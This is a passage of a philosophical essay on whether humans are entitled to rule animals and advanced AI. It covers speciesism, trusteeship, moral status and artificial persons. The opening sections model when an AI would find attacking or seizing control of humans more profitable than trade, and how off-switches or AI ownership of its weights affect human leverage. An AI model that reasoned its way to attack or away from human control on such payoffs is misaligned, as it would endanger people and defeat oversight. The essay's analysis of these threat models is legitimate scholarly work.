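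That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges will do. If each exchange is worth only a fraction $d$ of the one before, endless trade is worth $3/(1-d)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a party that discounted the future by more than about 20 percent a year would still prefer to attack. The condition is easier to meet when trade is more frequent and harder to meet when the other side might end the trade by attacking.

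Peace is not guaranteed even when trade is worth more than attack, because a side that expects the other to attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AI is dangerous, so that humans show they mean to cooperate by giving something up. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite research including a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This gives the mechanism some support, but the evidence comes from humans, whose abilities differ far less than those of humans and a very advanced AI might.

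### How large a gap the bargain can survive

The model's payoffs are the same for both sides, so it does not show what happens as one side pulls ahead. A simpler example does. The figures are purely illustrative. Suppose an AI that attacks gains 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 50, while peaceful trade would give it 20. Attack pays when

$$100p - 50(1-p) > 20$$

that is, when $p$ is greater than 70/150, or about 0.47. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the AI expects 10 from an attack and prefers to trade. With a 50 percent chance it expects 25, and prefers to attack. Nothing else about the humans has changed, and they are as willing to trade as before.

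More generally, if a win brings $G$, a defeat costs $L$ and trade brings $T$, attack pays once $p$ exceeds $(T+L)/(G+L)$.

| Illustrative case | Gain from winning | Loss from defeat | Value of trade | Attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Defeat costs the AI little | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Trade is worth more | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0.73 |

A growing gap in power tends to weaken the bargain by making the stronger party more likely to win and reducing what it would lose in defeat. An AI with a 99 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 1 percent chance of losing 5 would expect to gain almost 99 from an attack. To make peace the better choice, trade would have to be worth nearly as much as everything the AI could seize.

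Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could remain valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might prefer to take the power supply and let them starve.

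Comparative advantage shows only that the AI would gain something from trading with humans. For peace, it has to gain more from trade than from attack. Oxen were useful for ploughing for thousands of years, and farmers yoked them to make them work. An AI that needed human labour might likewise find it cheaper to compel people than to pay them.

Even if peace holds, its terms may be poor for the weaker side. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and an AI that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, it could expect 72 percent and the humans 8. A settlement that left humans with 10 percent would then be better than war for both sides. Gauthier would forbid bargaining from a threat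 of war, but an AI that did better by threatening would have no self-interested reason to accept his rule.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal has a limit, and write that for an all-powerful AI "no human-AI cooperation is possible". They think an AI would have to be extremely strong to reach that point, able to win with little loss before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. To keep the gap from growing that far, they would make an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own capabilities without human oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. In the illustrative example, this would reduce what the AI gains by winning.

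*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans either trust an AI or shut it down first. Once the AI stands to gain by fighting, trust is no longer stable and conflict is the only equilibrium. Humans who foresee that point have a reason to act before the AI's chances improve, and the AI has a reason to fear that they will. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, which builds on Salib and Goldstein's game, notes that there is still almost no formal modelling of how humans and such systems would interact. The results so far come from a few simple games with payoffs that their authors chose.

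An off-switch makes attack riskier for the AI in these games, even if the switch works only some of the time. Some experts worry that legal rights for AI would make it unlawful to use one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time, and that the law could balance an AI's rights against human safety in the same way. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need and of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unless such a right had exceptions, it could take away some of the human leverage that Salib and Goldstein want to keep.

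*Against Coercion* also suggests that a superintelligent AI might keep to an agreement with humans because AI systems would want the agreement to protect them from each other. This could restore some equality of power, but only among the AI systems. They would have reason to include one another, since each could harm the others, but they would not need to include humans who could neither threaten them nor offer them much. Humans might then be in Rosko's position, protected only if one of the parties cared enough about them to insist on it.

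## The view that humans may put humans first

Bob did not need anything from Rosko to care about him. Some philosophers think that humans' concern for each other likewise does not depend on a bargain. They think people may put other humans first simply because they are human, much as parents may put their own children first. Critics call this speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Most of these critics consider it a prejudice like racism, though some defenders of the view accept the label.

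### Williams on the human prejudice

The best-known defence comes from the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, starts from an assumption that Renaissance admirers of mankind shared with Martin Luther, who thought mankind wretched. Both assumed that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Williams denies that there is any such scheme. If the universe has no point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. (He thinks that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe make the same mistake. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said he was less impressed by it than some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

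Humans can still matter from a human point of view. When rescuers hear that people are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking how clever the people are. Some critics think this commits the rescuers to believing that humans matter more than other creatures in an absolute sense. Williams answers that the rescuers' response need only express the fact that humans are "more important to us".

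Other critics object that "she's human" is no more a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they seldom cited race alone. They made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep them in power. People who put humans first do not usually make further claims of this kind, and Williams doubts that such claims would help. Humans have literature and pigs do not, but it is hard to see why that makes it right to eat pigs. Someone would have to add that it is simply better for literature to flourish than for pigs to flourish, which relies on the cosmic scale again. He admits that this difference from racism does not prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice.

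The philosopher Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because most humans are persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time. He applies this test to each individual, so a newborn baby fails it. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If the answer is that people value self-awareness, they value human beings too.

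This puts the two views on a level, but it does not put Williams's ahead. Someone who denies that humans matter more is also judging from a human point of view, as Ned Hettinger's teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, point out. The lack of a cosmic scale removes one objection to favouring humans without giving anybody a reason to do it. (Whether moral standards exist independently of what anyone values is a separate dispute.)

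Many utilitarians try to correct for bias by imagining an observer who takes in all the world's suffering equally. Williams also objects to this device, because he thinks that anyone who really did this for a few seconds would find it unendurable and would want to destroy the planet to end the suffering. This proves less than he thinks, since a hospital manager can see, without feeling any patient's pain, that ten patients in pain need more morphine than one. He argues more convincingly that concern for animals is already part of human life, as the word "humane" suggests. He did not mean to excuse cruelty, and he thought that opponents of speciesism were quite often right about particular policies.

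### The benevolent aliens

Williams says that humans on Earth do not have to deal with any other creature that can answer back. (He wrote this before AI systems could argue about ethics.) So he imagines intelligent visitors from space, beginning with easy cases.

If the aliens came to eat people, it would be crazy to debate whether they had a right to. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that if a tiger attacked him, he would defend himself and not his right. Aliens who came to help, in ways that humans recognised as help, would also be a fairly easy case.

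Williams next imagines aliens who are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and who want to live very close to people. Some philosophers would say that only their kindness matters morally. He wonders whether people could set the disgust aside, especially if the aliens gently aimed to make the rest of the world more like themselves.

In the hardest case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have long run peaceful societies, and have found that these societies need running because too much self-assertion by a species or culture causes instability. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects people to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians probably among the collaborators. The resisters would call on people to defend humanity.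 He regards this as an ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species, much like Basque separatists' appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already act on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human, but have never needed to spell it out because no other animal can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

The collaborators need principles they can share with the aliens. Such principles might recommend only a non-aggression pact, with the two species living apart. But if humans and aliens have to live together, shared principles might not protect human peculiarities or even require the aliens to tolerate them.

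Suppose the aliens, who are fair-minded and know human history well, conclude that humans cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until they are gone. Williams does not say that the aliens would be right, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he does not see how collaborators who hesitated could be sure their reluctance was not one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

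Singer replied in 2009 that in wars and ethnic conflicts, people ask which side you are on to make doubters look like traitors, and that the right answer is the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that removing humanity could be the only way to prevent much greater misery and injustice, but he would accept humanity's removal if it were. Williams was therefore right that some of his opponents would take this position.

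Someone who thinks it wrong to kill any self-aware being that wants to live could join the resisters without feeling any special loyalty to humans. She would take the aliens' side if humans set out to remove them. She could also object to the aliens' management on general grounds, just as colonised peoples have often objected to human rulers who claimed to know better.

### The comparison with racism

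In a detailed 2009 attack on Williams's essay, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that the difference Williams sees between racism and favouring humans is an accident of history. Racists could have treated "he's white" as a reason that needs no support, and people who favour humans could have offered bad excuses, such as that humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have in fact worked, and that a fact about people can be deep without being necessary. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't defeat the comparison with racism, because a racist who offers no excuse is no better than one who offers a bad one.

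Savulescu also denies that opponents of speciesism need a cosmic scale of value, since they can appeal to qualities that people already value or to the badness of suffering. Grau replies that someone who values rationality and not humanity has no firmer foundation for her values than Williams has for his. Grau claims only that being human is one of the things that can matter morally, and he does not try to say when or how much. He finds the arguments against factory farming completely convincing, and he allows that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to a human's or higher.

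The American philosopher Cora Diamond gives a different explanation of why being human matters. In a 1978 essay on eating meat, she points out that people do not eat their dead, even when someone healthy has died in an accident and the meat would be good. A corpse cannot suffer and has no self-awareness, so Singer's principles do not explain this. Diamond, who is a vegetarian, thinks that people learn what a human being is partly through practices such as not eating the dead, naming babies and holding funerals. On her account, "human" in everyday moral thought is more than a biological label. She later defended Williams, arguing that Singer and the American philosopher Jeff McMahan had misunderstood an essay of his that belongs with his wider criticism of moral theories.

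Diamond explains well why it seems natural to give humans a special place. But a practice can show what people care about without showing that they are right to care about it. Slave-owning societies also had practices that taught children who counted as one of them, such as burying slaves apart.

### Shared history and existing value

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary because nobody earns it. But nobody earns a brother either, and most people think a woman may save her drowning brother instead of two strangers. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use a case like this to ask which attachments justify favouritism. The woman would not be justified in saving one person and letting two others drown merely because the one was of her own race. A defender of favouring humans therefore has to show that belonging to the same species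 is more like being siblings than like being of the same race.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested one way to do this. He argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. Pugh and colleagues give the example of the Great Pyramid of Giza. If builders could put up a finer pyramid only by demolishing it, there might be good reason not to. G. A. Cohen called this particular valuing. He used the term personal valuing for cases where a thing matters because of its relation to the people who value it, such as a battered dining table made by a much-loved relative.

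He thought people could value humanity both because humans are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He said he would not want genetic engineering to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because those features are part of the whole that people cherish.

Pugh and colleagues find several limits to this argument. G. A. Cohen himself accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep what exists. His attitude may also just be status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current state of things because it is current. Improving something also need not mean replacing it. For example, a treatment that slowed ageing would preserve abilities that people now lose.

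The argument is also awkward for defenders of human rule. Tigers and coral reefs already exist and are at least as hard to replace as a pyramid, so a consistent follower of G. A. Cohen would have a reason to protect them from humans who want to put something more useful in their place.

Pugh and colleagues offer a more cautious version, based on shared history. Humans share with one another, and with no other species, the history in which they developed their distinctive abilities. Pugh and colleagues return to Williams's burning building to see how much this justifies. Suppose a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all the abilities of a person. They think she must save the alien, but that she may save the human if the human is a person too. On their view, we may favour a human over another being when their other claims are equal, but not when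 the other being has a stronger claim.

McMahan doubts that species membership matters at all. Even if it did, he argues, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans, and people's basic duties to other animals would stay the same. Pugh and colleagues concede that even their cautious version might be speciesist. Another difficulty is that a nationalist could use the same argument, because people share more history with their compatriots than with foreigners.

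### Weighting others by closeness

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, builds such differences of degree into a general theory. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that a rational agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's own identity each being carries:

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\, w(i)$$

Here $w(i)$ is the welfare of being $i$, and $c_u(i)$ is its connectedness to $u$, where $u$ is the pattern of memories, relationships and values that makes the agent who she is. Hendrycks wants a weighting between that of an egoist, who would give herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and that of a utilitarian, who would give every sentient being the same weight.

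In his preferred version, beings that carry the same piece of information divide the credit for it. If only a woman and her husband remember their honeymoon, each gets half the credit for that memory. If 300 million people speak her language, each gets one 300-millionth of the credit for it. Strangers therefore get very little weight, because millions of other people also carry nearly all the information they share with her.

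Hendrycks estimates the weights for a representative person from guesses about how much time people spend together, how quickly the effects fade and how distinctive the shared experience is. The last column below shows each weight divided by the weight for a foreign stranger.

| Being | Weight | Compared with a foreign stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 | 920 billion times |
| Only child | 0.085 | 135 billion times |
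| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 110 billion times |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 32 billion times |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 6 billion times |
| Stranger of the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 12 times |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Non-human primate | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about a tenth |
| Chicken or fish | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 1/6,700 |

These weights do not put humans first. The family dog counts for more than three-quarters as much as all 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined, and the AI companion counts for more than the best friend. The weights also allow bias among humans. The ratio between the weights of a stranger from one's own culture and a foreigner is slightly larger than the ratio between those of a foreigner and a chimpanzee.

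Hendrycks says that shared race gives only negligible reason for concern, and that eigenism is therefore "not classic tribalism". In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that shared race should give no reason at all. The blogger also objects that parents should help their child for the child's sake, not because the child is partly them.

Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, and different guesses would change them. He adds that people have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone gains from a society that condemns cruelty. But this protection comes from mutual advantage, so it is weakest for beings that have nothing to contribute. Changing the guesses would not easily remove the bias towards one's own culture, since culture is one of the things that people share.

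Eigenism is appealing partly because it avoids utilitarian arguments for replacing humanity, which AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns could influence people at AI companies. But the formula applies to AI systems too, and an AI that had no history with any particular person would have almost no reason to care about people. Hendrycks therefore wants AI systems to build long, private relationships with individuals. He would restrict their autonomy until they become part of human society, but he does not think humans should aim to rule them permanently.

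### What children would save

If favouring humans is as basic as Williams suggests, we might expect it to appear early in life. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues tested this in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), using a story about two sinking boats. The boats carried between one and a hundred humans, dogs or pigs, and nobody on board could swim. Participants could save only one boat, or answer "can't decide". The first study compared 207 children aged five to nine with 222 American adults.

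| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| One human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig over one human | 18% | 3% |

With a hundred dogs in one boat and one human in the other, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs and 61 percent of the adults saved the human. (The paper's abstract has "almost all" adults choosing the human over a hundred dogs or pigs, which is too strong for the dogs in this study.)

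The children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about the animals' minds do not explain the gap between them. Children who were regularly around dogs favoured humans less. In a second study, 61 children and 64 adults said what a man who always does the right thing would do. The results were similar, which suggests that the children were not just saving the animals they liked.

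A follow-up study, *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), separated the effects of species and intelligence. The researchers told 152 children and 155 adults in the United States and Spain about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all could feel pain equally. In both countries, children were less inclined than adults to save a person over an equally clever monkey. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, adults on average still leaned slightly towards the person, while children leaned towards the monkey.

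Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn the strong preference for humans from those around them, perhaps in adolescence. However, they did not test adolescents, and they found no clear trend between ages five and nine. Most of their participants were white, and all the choices were hypothetical. Still, the results count against the idea that a strong preference for humans is a fixed part of human nature from early childhood. Williams never made that claim, and he left open whether people could escape the preference.

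The studies cannot show whether the children or the adults are right. The children may not yet understand what a human death means, or the adults may have learned to discount animals because they eat them. Learning a view from others does not make it a prejudice, since people also learn from others that slavery is wrong. The researchers also asked only whom to save, not who should be in charge.

### From favouring to ruling

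If humans may favour humans, they may often rescue a human first, at least when other claims are equal. They may also defend one another, such as by killing the mosquitoes that carry malaria or resisting an AI that tries to seize control of them. Rescue and defence can require considerable power over other species, since people need farmland and have to keep locusts off it. But these needs justify only as much power as it takes to meet them. For example, villagers may shoot a tiger to save a child, but this does not give them the right to decide whether tigers will exist in a thousand years.

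Parents are the usual model for partiality, and their case shows the same limit. A mother's love is a reason to give her own child more, such as by feeding that child before the neighbour's. But it gives her no authority over the neighbour's children, so she may not put them to work for her own child or decide where they will live.

When someone has power over both sides, partiality usually counts against them. A judge must step aside if her son is a party to the case. A trustee who spends the beneficiaries' money on his own family abuses his position. Williams says that humans will always act as trustees for other animals, because the animals cannot speak for themselves. If so, humans who favour humans have a conflict of interest in that role.

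A defender might answer that governments favour their own citizens and can still be legitimate, but this loyalty does not entitle a government to govern foreigners. Other animals are more like the foreigners here, because humans rule them even though they are outside the group that human loyalty serves.

Two mothers may each put their own child first, and humans and Williams's aliens may each put their own species first. But humans and the aliens cannot both be entitled to govern each other, as they would be if loyalty to one's own kind were enough for a right to rule. A defender of partiality can therefore escape the role-reversal objection, because an AI's loyalty to other AI systems would not give it a right to rule humans, but by the same reasoning humans' loyalty to each other does not give them a right to rule pigs.

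## The view that reason and moral agency entitle humans to govern

Many people who think that humans may govern the living world say that governing is a job for moral agents, and that humans are the only moral agents on Earth. They rely on the fact that humans can answer for their decisions. A minister who floods a valley for a reservoir can hear the objections, explain why she went ahead and resign if she was wrong, while a beaver that floods a valley can do none of this. Being able to answer for one's decisions might give one authority over outsiders, though loyalty to one's own kind does not.

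The ability this view relies on is more than intelligence. The New York Review of Books describes it as stepping back from a belief or desire and asking whether it gives good reason to act. For instance, a woman who thinks badly of a colleague may realise that her opinion comes only from jealousy. As far as anyone knows, other animals do not examine their motives in this way.

This argument improves on the argument from dominance by giving a reason to leave power with humans, since nobody else could use it responsibly. But being the only one qualified to govern does not give anyone a general right to govern. Like the argument from necessity, this one supports power over animals only when humans use it for the animals' own good. The only doctor on a plane may treat an unconscious passenger without his consent, but she may not test a new drug on him to help her other patients. To justify a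 wider right, a defender has to add that beings with reason rank above beings without it.

### Kant's lords of nature

Immanuel Kant argues that a rational being can choose its own ends and hold itself to laws that it could will for everyone. Such a being is an end in itself, so nobody may use it merely as a means. Kant thinks animals lack reason and classes them with things, which people may dispose of as they please. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he writes that humans hold the title of lord of nature because they alone on Earth can set their own ends, but only on the condition that they direct themselves and nature towards a moral purpose and not just towards their own happiness.

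Kant still thought cruelty to animals was wrong. In *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, Peter Levine quotes Kant's example of a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. In Kant's view, the man fails in no duty to the dog, since a dog cannot judge. But he damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, herself a leading Kantian, argues in *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022) that this explanation is incoherent. If animals are enough like people for someone to be cruel to them, then whatever makes cruelty to people wrong also makes cruelty to animals wrong. Shooting the dog can make the man callous only because a dog, unlike firewood, can be a victim of cruelty.

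### Dominion and stewardship

Bramhall based human rule on God's grant of dominion in Genesis. *Stewards of Creation* quotes the lines that follow the grant, which give humans plants and fruit to eat and do not mention meat. God permits meat only after the Flood, so on a literal reading, the original grant let humans rule the animals but not eat them.

Christians have long taken dominion to involve responsibility. According to *God, the Bible and the Environment* (2017), the early Christian writers Ambrose of Milan and John Chrysostom saw Adam's naming of the animals as a sign of both his power over them and his responsibility towards them.

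Pope Francis (2015), in *Laudato Si*, gives the best-known modern version of this reading. His passage on Genesis, which also appears in Crux's *Laudato Si* (2015), denies that dominion "justifies absolute domination", since the Bible also tells people to "till and keep" the garden. He rejects the idea that might is right, and writes that the ultimate purpose of other creatures "is not to be found in us". He still holds that humans have a unique worth, and complains that some people show more zeal for protecting other species than for defending human dignity. But he says that if people make part of the natural world their own, it is "only to administer it for the good of all".

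### Trusteeship and factory farming

A steward of this kind is a trustee. In law, a donor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for the sake of the beneficiaries. A ruler who is a trustee likewise governs on behalf of others, within the limits of their interests, and loses the right to rule by abusing it. Believers can name God as the donor, while non-believers can leave the donor out and say that power over those who cannot consent is rightful only if its holder uses it for their good.

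Francis leaves some doubt about whether animals are beneficiaries of this trust or part of the property. He thinks that other creatures have purposes of their own, but he also calls the natural environment "the patrimony of all humanity", and the failure he mentions is that rich consumers rob poor nations and future generations. If the beneficiaries are all human, a rancher who keeps his pasture healthy for his grandchildren is a good trustee however he treats his cattle, but if the cattle are beneficiaries too, he has to run the ranch partly for their benefit.

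Factory farming is a good test of trusteeship because farmers control almost everything about the animals' lives. Breeders have selected broiler chickens to grow so fast that many go lame, and farmers usually send them to slaughter at about six weeks old. A pregnant sow in a gestation crate cannot turn around. These methods make meat cheaper but do not benefit the animals. If chickens and pigs are beneficiaries, it is hard to think of a clearer breach of trust, since the trustee uses their whole lives for his own profit. A trustee must also open his accounts to inspection, but several American states have passed laws against secret filming on farms.

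Farmers could reply that trustees may draw a reasonable fee, and that a shepherd who protects his sheep and feeds them through the winter might count their wool as his. This argument does not justify killing a broiler chicken in return for six weeks of feed. A farmer could also say that the chicken would never have lived without him. But parents cannot excuse starving a child by pointing out that they created her, and it is doubtful whether a broiler's life is good enough for anyone to take credit for it.

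If factory farming is a breach of trust, humans cannot appeal to trusteeship to justify the power they now have over farm animals. It is less clear who should replace them, because a court that removes a trustee appoints another, and so far there are no other moral agents to appoint. People could, however, set up institutions to represent the animals.

### Korsgaard on what reason adds

Korsgaard agrees that only humans are moral agents, but denies that this makes them more important than other animals. In her view all value is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good is good for someone and whatever is important is important to someone. A rotten log is good for a beetle but in a gardener's way. On this view, there is no standpoint outside all creatures from which the gardener's good matters more than the beetle's. Humans are not "the universe's darlings", she writes in her 2018 book *Fellow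 Creatures* (quoted in Metapsychology's *Fellow Creatures*). Williams had also rejected a cosmic scale of importance, but he still put humans first.

Korsgaard rejects two common arguments for human superiority. The first is that humans can be morally good and other animals cannot. She replies that moral standards do not apply to animals, so it makes no sense to rank animals by them or to judge a cat morally for killing a wren. The second is that human lives contain art, music and science. She answers that these are good only for creatures that can appreciate them, so a cow's life is no worse without them.

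Korsgaard thinks Kant's best reason for denying duties to animals was that rational beings make moral laws for themselves and each other, and animals take no part. But a law can protect beings who did not help make it, as Nussbaum also argued about the social contract. Korsgaard then argues that when people act, they assume that their choices can make laws for themselves and others, which only rational beings can assume. They also assume that their own good is worth pursuing, and the only ground for this is that things can be good or bad for them. Things can be good or bad for a cow too, so people must also treat the cow's good as worth pursuing. As Sebo (2019) summarises the argument, anyone who values anything must value all sentient beings as ends.

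An egoist would reject the step from "my good matters to me" to "my good matters to everyone". But Kant takes much the same step when he argues for duties to other people, so a Kantian can hardly object to it only when it is applied to animals. The claim that all value is tethered, meaning that anything good must be good for someone, is easier to doubt. A critical review, *Fellow Creatures*, compares the actual world with a much emptier one inhabited by blob-fish, and finds it implausible that neither world is better. Korsgaard accepts this implication.

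She concludes that people should not eat animals, even from "humane" farms, or experiment on them. In her view, people may keep pets and working animals only if this is compatible with the animals' good and social institutions prevent the animals from being wholly at the mercy of individual people. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures* quotes her calling people's treatment of animals a "moral atrocity of enormous proportions".

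But she also opposes ending predation by controlling wild animals' breeding. She calls this "creation ethics" and compares it to gentrification, because it moves one community out to make room for a more manageable one. Replacing tigers with tamer animals does not help the tigers. For Korsgaard, reason makes humans responsible for what they do to other animals but does not entitle them to redesign the living world.

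### A threshold or a scale

Anyone who justifies human rule by saying that reason raises humans above animals ranks beings by an ability, so they have to say what happens when another being, such as a more capable AI, has more of it. People who think no creature ranks above another do not face this question, because on their view a more capable AI would not rank above humans either.

Full moral status is the highest status that philosophers usually discuss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, it includes a very stringent presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. Many philosophers think that a being has this status if its capacity for reason reaches a certain threshold, and that reasoning better than that doesn't raise its status. Rawls compared this to a circle, whose interior points are all equally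 inside it, however close they are to the centre. On this view, a brilliant judge has no higher status than a juror who struggles to follow the evidence.

A threshold need not be the last one, however. The philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* gives the example of a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences in students' Spanish do not affect which class they join, but large ones do. Agar calls this a weak threshold, as opposed to a strong one, above which no improvement makes a difference, however large.

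| How reason affects status | Humans compared with each other | A far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| One strong threshold | Equal | Equal to humans, if it qualifies |
| Several weak thresholds | Equal | Might rank above humans |
| Continuous scale | Unequal | Would rank above humans |

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan defends a single threshold, the ability to respond to reasons. One argument for this view is that others have to argue with a being that has this ability instead of just managing it, and they can hold it responsible. It is hard to see how responding to reasons better would make a comparable difference.

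Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, since a creature just below it loses a great deal over a tiny difference. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that crossing a threshold should change a being's status only moderately. This makes thresholds easier to defend, but it does little to support human rule, because a moderate difference in status would hardly entitle humans to treat pigs as property.

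### Beings above persons

Agar thinks that technology could create "post-persons", whose moral status would be higher than that of ordinary persons. He starts from the view of many philosophers that rocks have no moral status, sheep and other sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, seems to have no upper limit. Agar argues that if there are three levels of status within the range of minds that humans know, there are probably more in the vast range above it.

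Buchanan objects that nobody can describe the higher level. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if the higher level were a new kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it would already be able to do it. Humans would have to take the word of cleverer beings, just as Agar takes mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

McMahan argues that inviolability has degrees, so a being could have more protection than persons even though persons' rights are already inviolable. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop an accident that would destroy a town. It might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person even to save that many people.

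Agar expects post-persons to be bad for humans even if they always act rightly. Most people think it permissible to run lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys in search of treatments for human diseases. Humans may be safe from such experiments only because no other being has a higher status. If so, the arrival of post-persons would end this protection, and the human victims would have no valid complaint against the experimenters, only against whoever had created the post-persons. Since nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would come before everyone else's, Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

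Agar's evidence is weakest where he relies on how people treat animals. If Korsgaard is right that experiments on animals are wrong, the experiments do not show that beings of higher moral status may sacrifice those of lower status. The three known levels of status also seem to differ in kind, since sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can weigh reasons. A being that weighed reasons far better than persons do would have more of an ability they already have. Agar can reply that humans cannot understand what would set a higher level apart, but then they have little reason to believe in that difference apart from a pattern of three cases.

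In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible, but not to the claim that creating them would be wrong. He points out that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so the right comparison is with a world where people treat animals only in justified ways. Animals in that world might be no worse off than if people had never existed.

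Douglas adds that even an uncompensated harm might be worth it. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world of other animals. The people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of them would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it is not clear that the observer should hold back. This is a good reply to anyone who looks only at the harm. But the observer has nothing to lose, while humans deciding whether to create post-persons would be in the animals' position.

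The bioethicist David Wasserman doubts that humans should defer to cleverer beings about moral status at all. He thinks it extreme, even for someone who believes in moral truths, to expect them to yield to expert reasoning as mathematical truths do. Agreement about slavery and women's rights came slowly and haltingly. Wasserman also doubts that cleverer beings would conclude that they rank higher. If they did, they might be perfectly sincere and still biased, since the conclusion would suit them. (Humans have the same problem when they insist that nothing could rank above a person.)

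The American philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), makes status a matter of degree. On his view, the same amount of welfare counts for more in a being of higher status. In the simplest version, the total value of an outcome is

$$V = \sum_i s_i\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the welfare of being $i$ and $s_i$ is its status. Kagan would use a few broad levels in practice, so that ordinary people do not outrank one another. But nothing in the formula reserves the top level for humans. If a mouse had a tenth of a human's status and an AI had ten times as much, humans would stand to the AI as mice stand to humans.

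The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that this counts capacity for welfare twice. Suppose, for illustration, that a good year is worth 10 units of welfare to a person and 1 to a mouse. Counting welfare equally already favours the person by 10 to 1. If the person's greater capacity for welfare also gives her ten times the status, the ratio becomes 100 to 1. Delon thinks a hierarchy could do without this multiplier, because there are already stronger reasons to protect creatures with a greater capacity for welfare. Without the multiplier, a very capable AI could still have more at stake than a human if it could feel, but its headache would count no more than an equally bad human one.

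### Artificial persons

If there is only one threshold, humans keep full status however capable AI becomes, but AI might cross the threshold too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that this could happen even if the AI felt nothing. They rely on the account of free and equal citizens that Rawls gave in *Political Liberalism*. To count as a full member of society, a being needs two "moral powers":

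- The capacity for a sense of justice is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them, not merely in line with them.
- The capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

Rawls wanted an account that citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy, so he avoided disputed theories of the mind.

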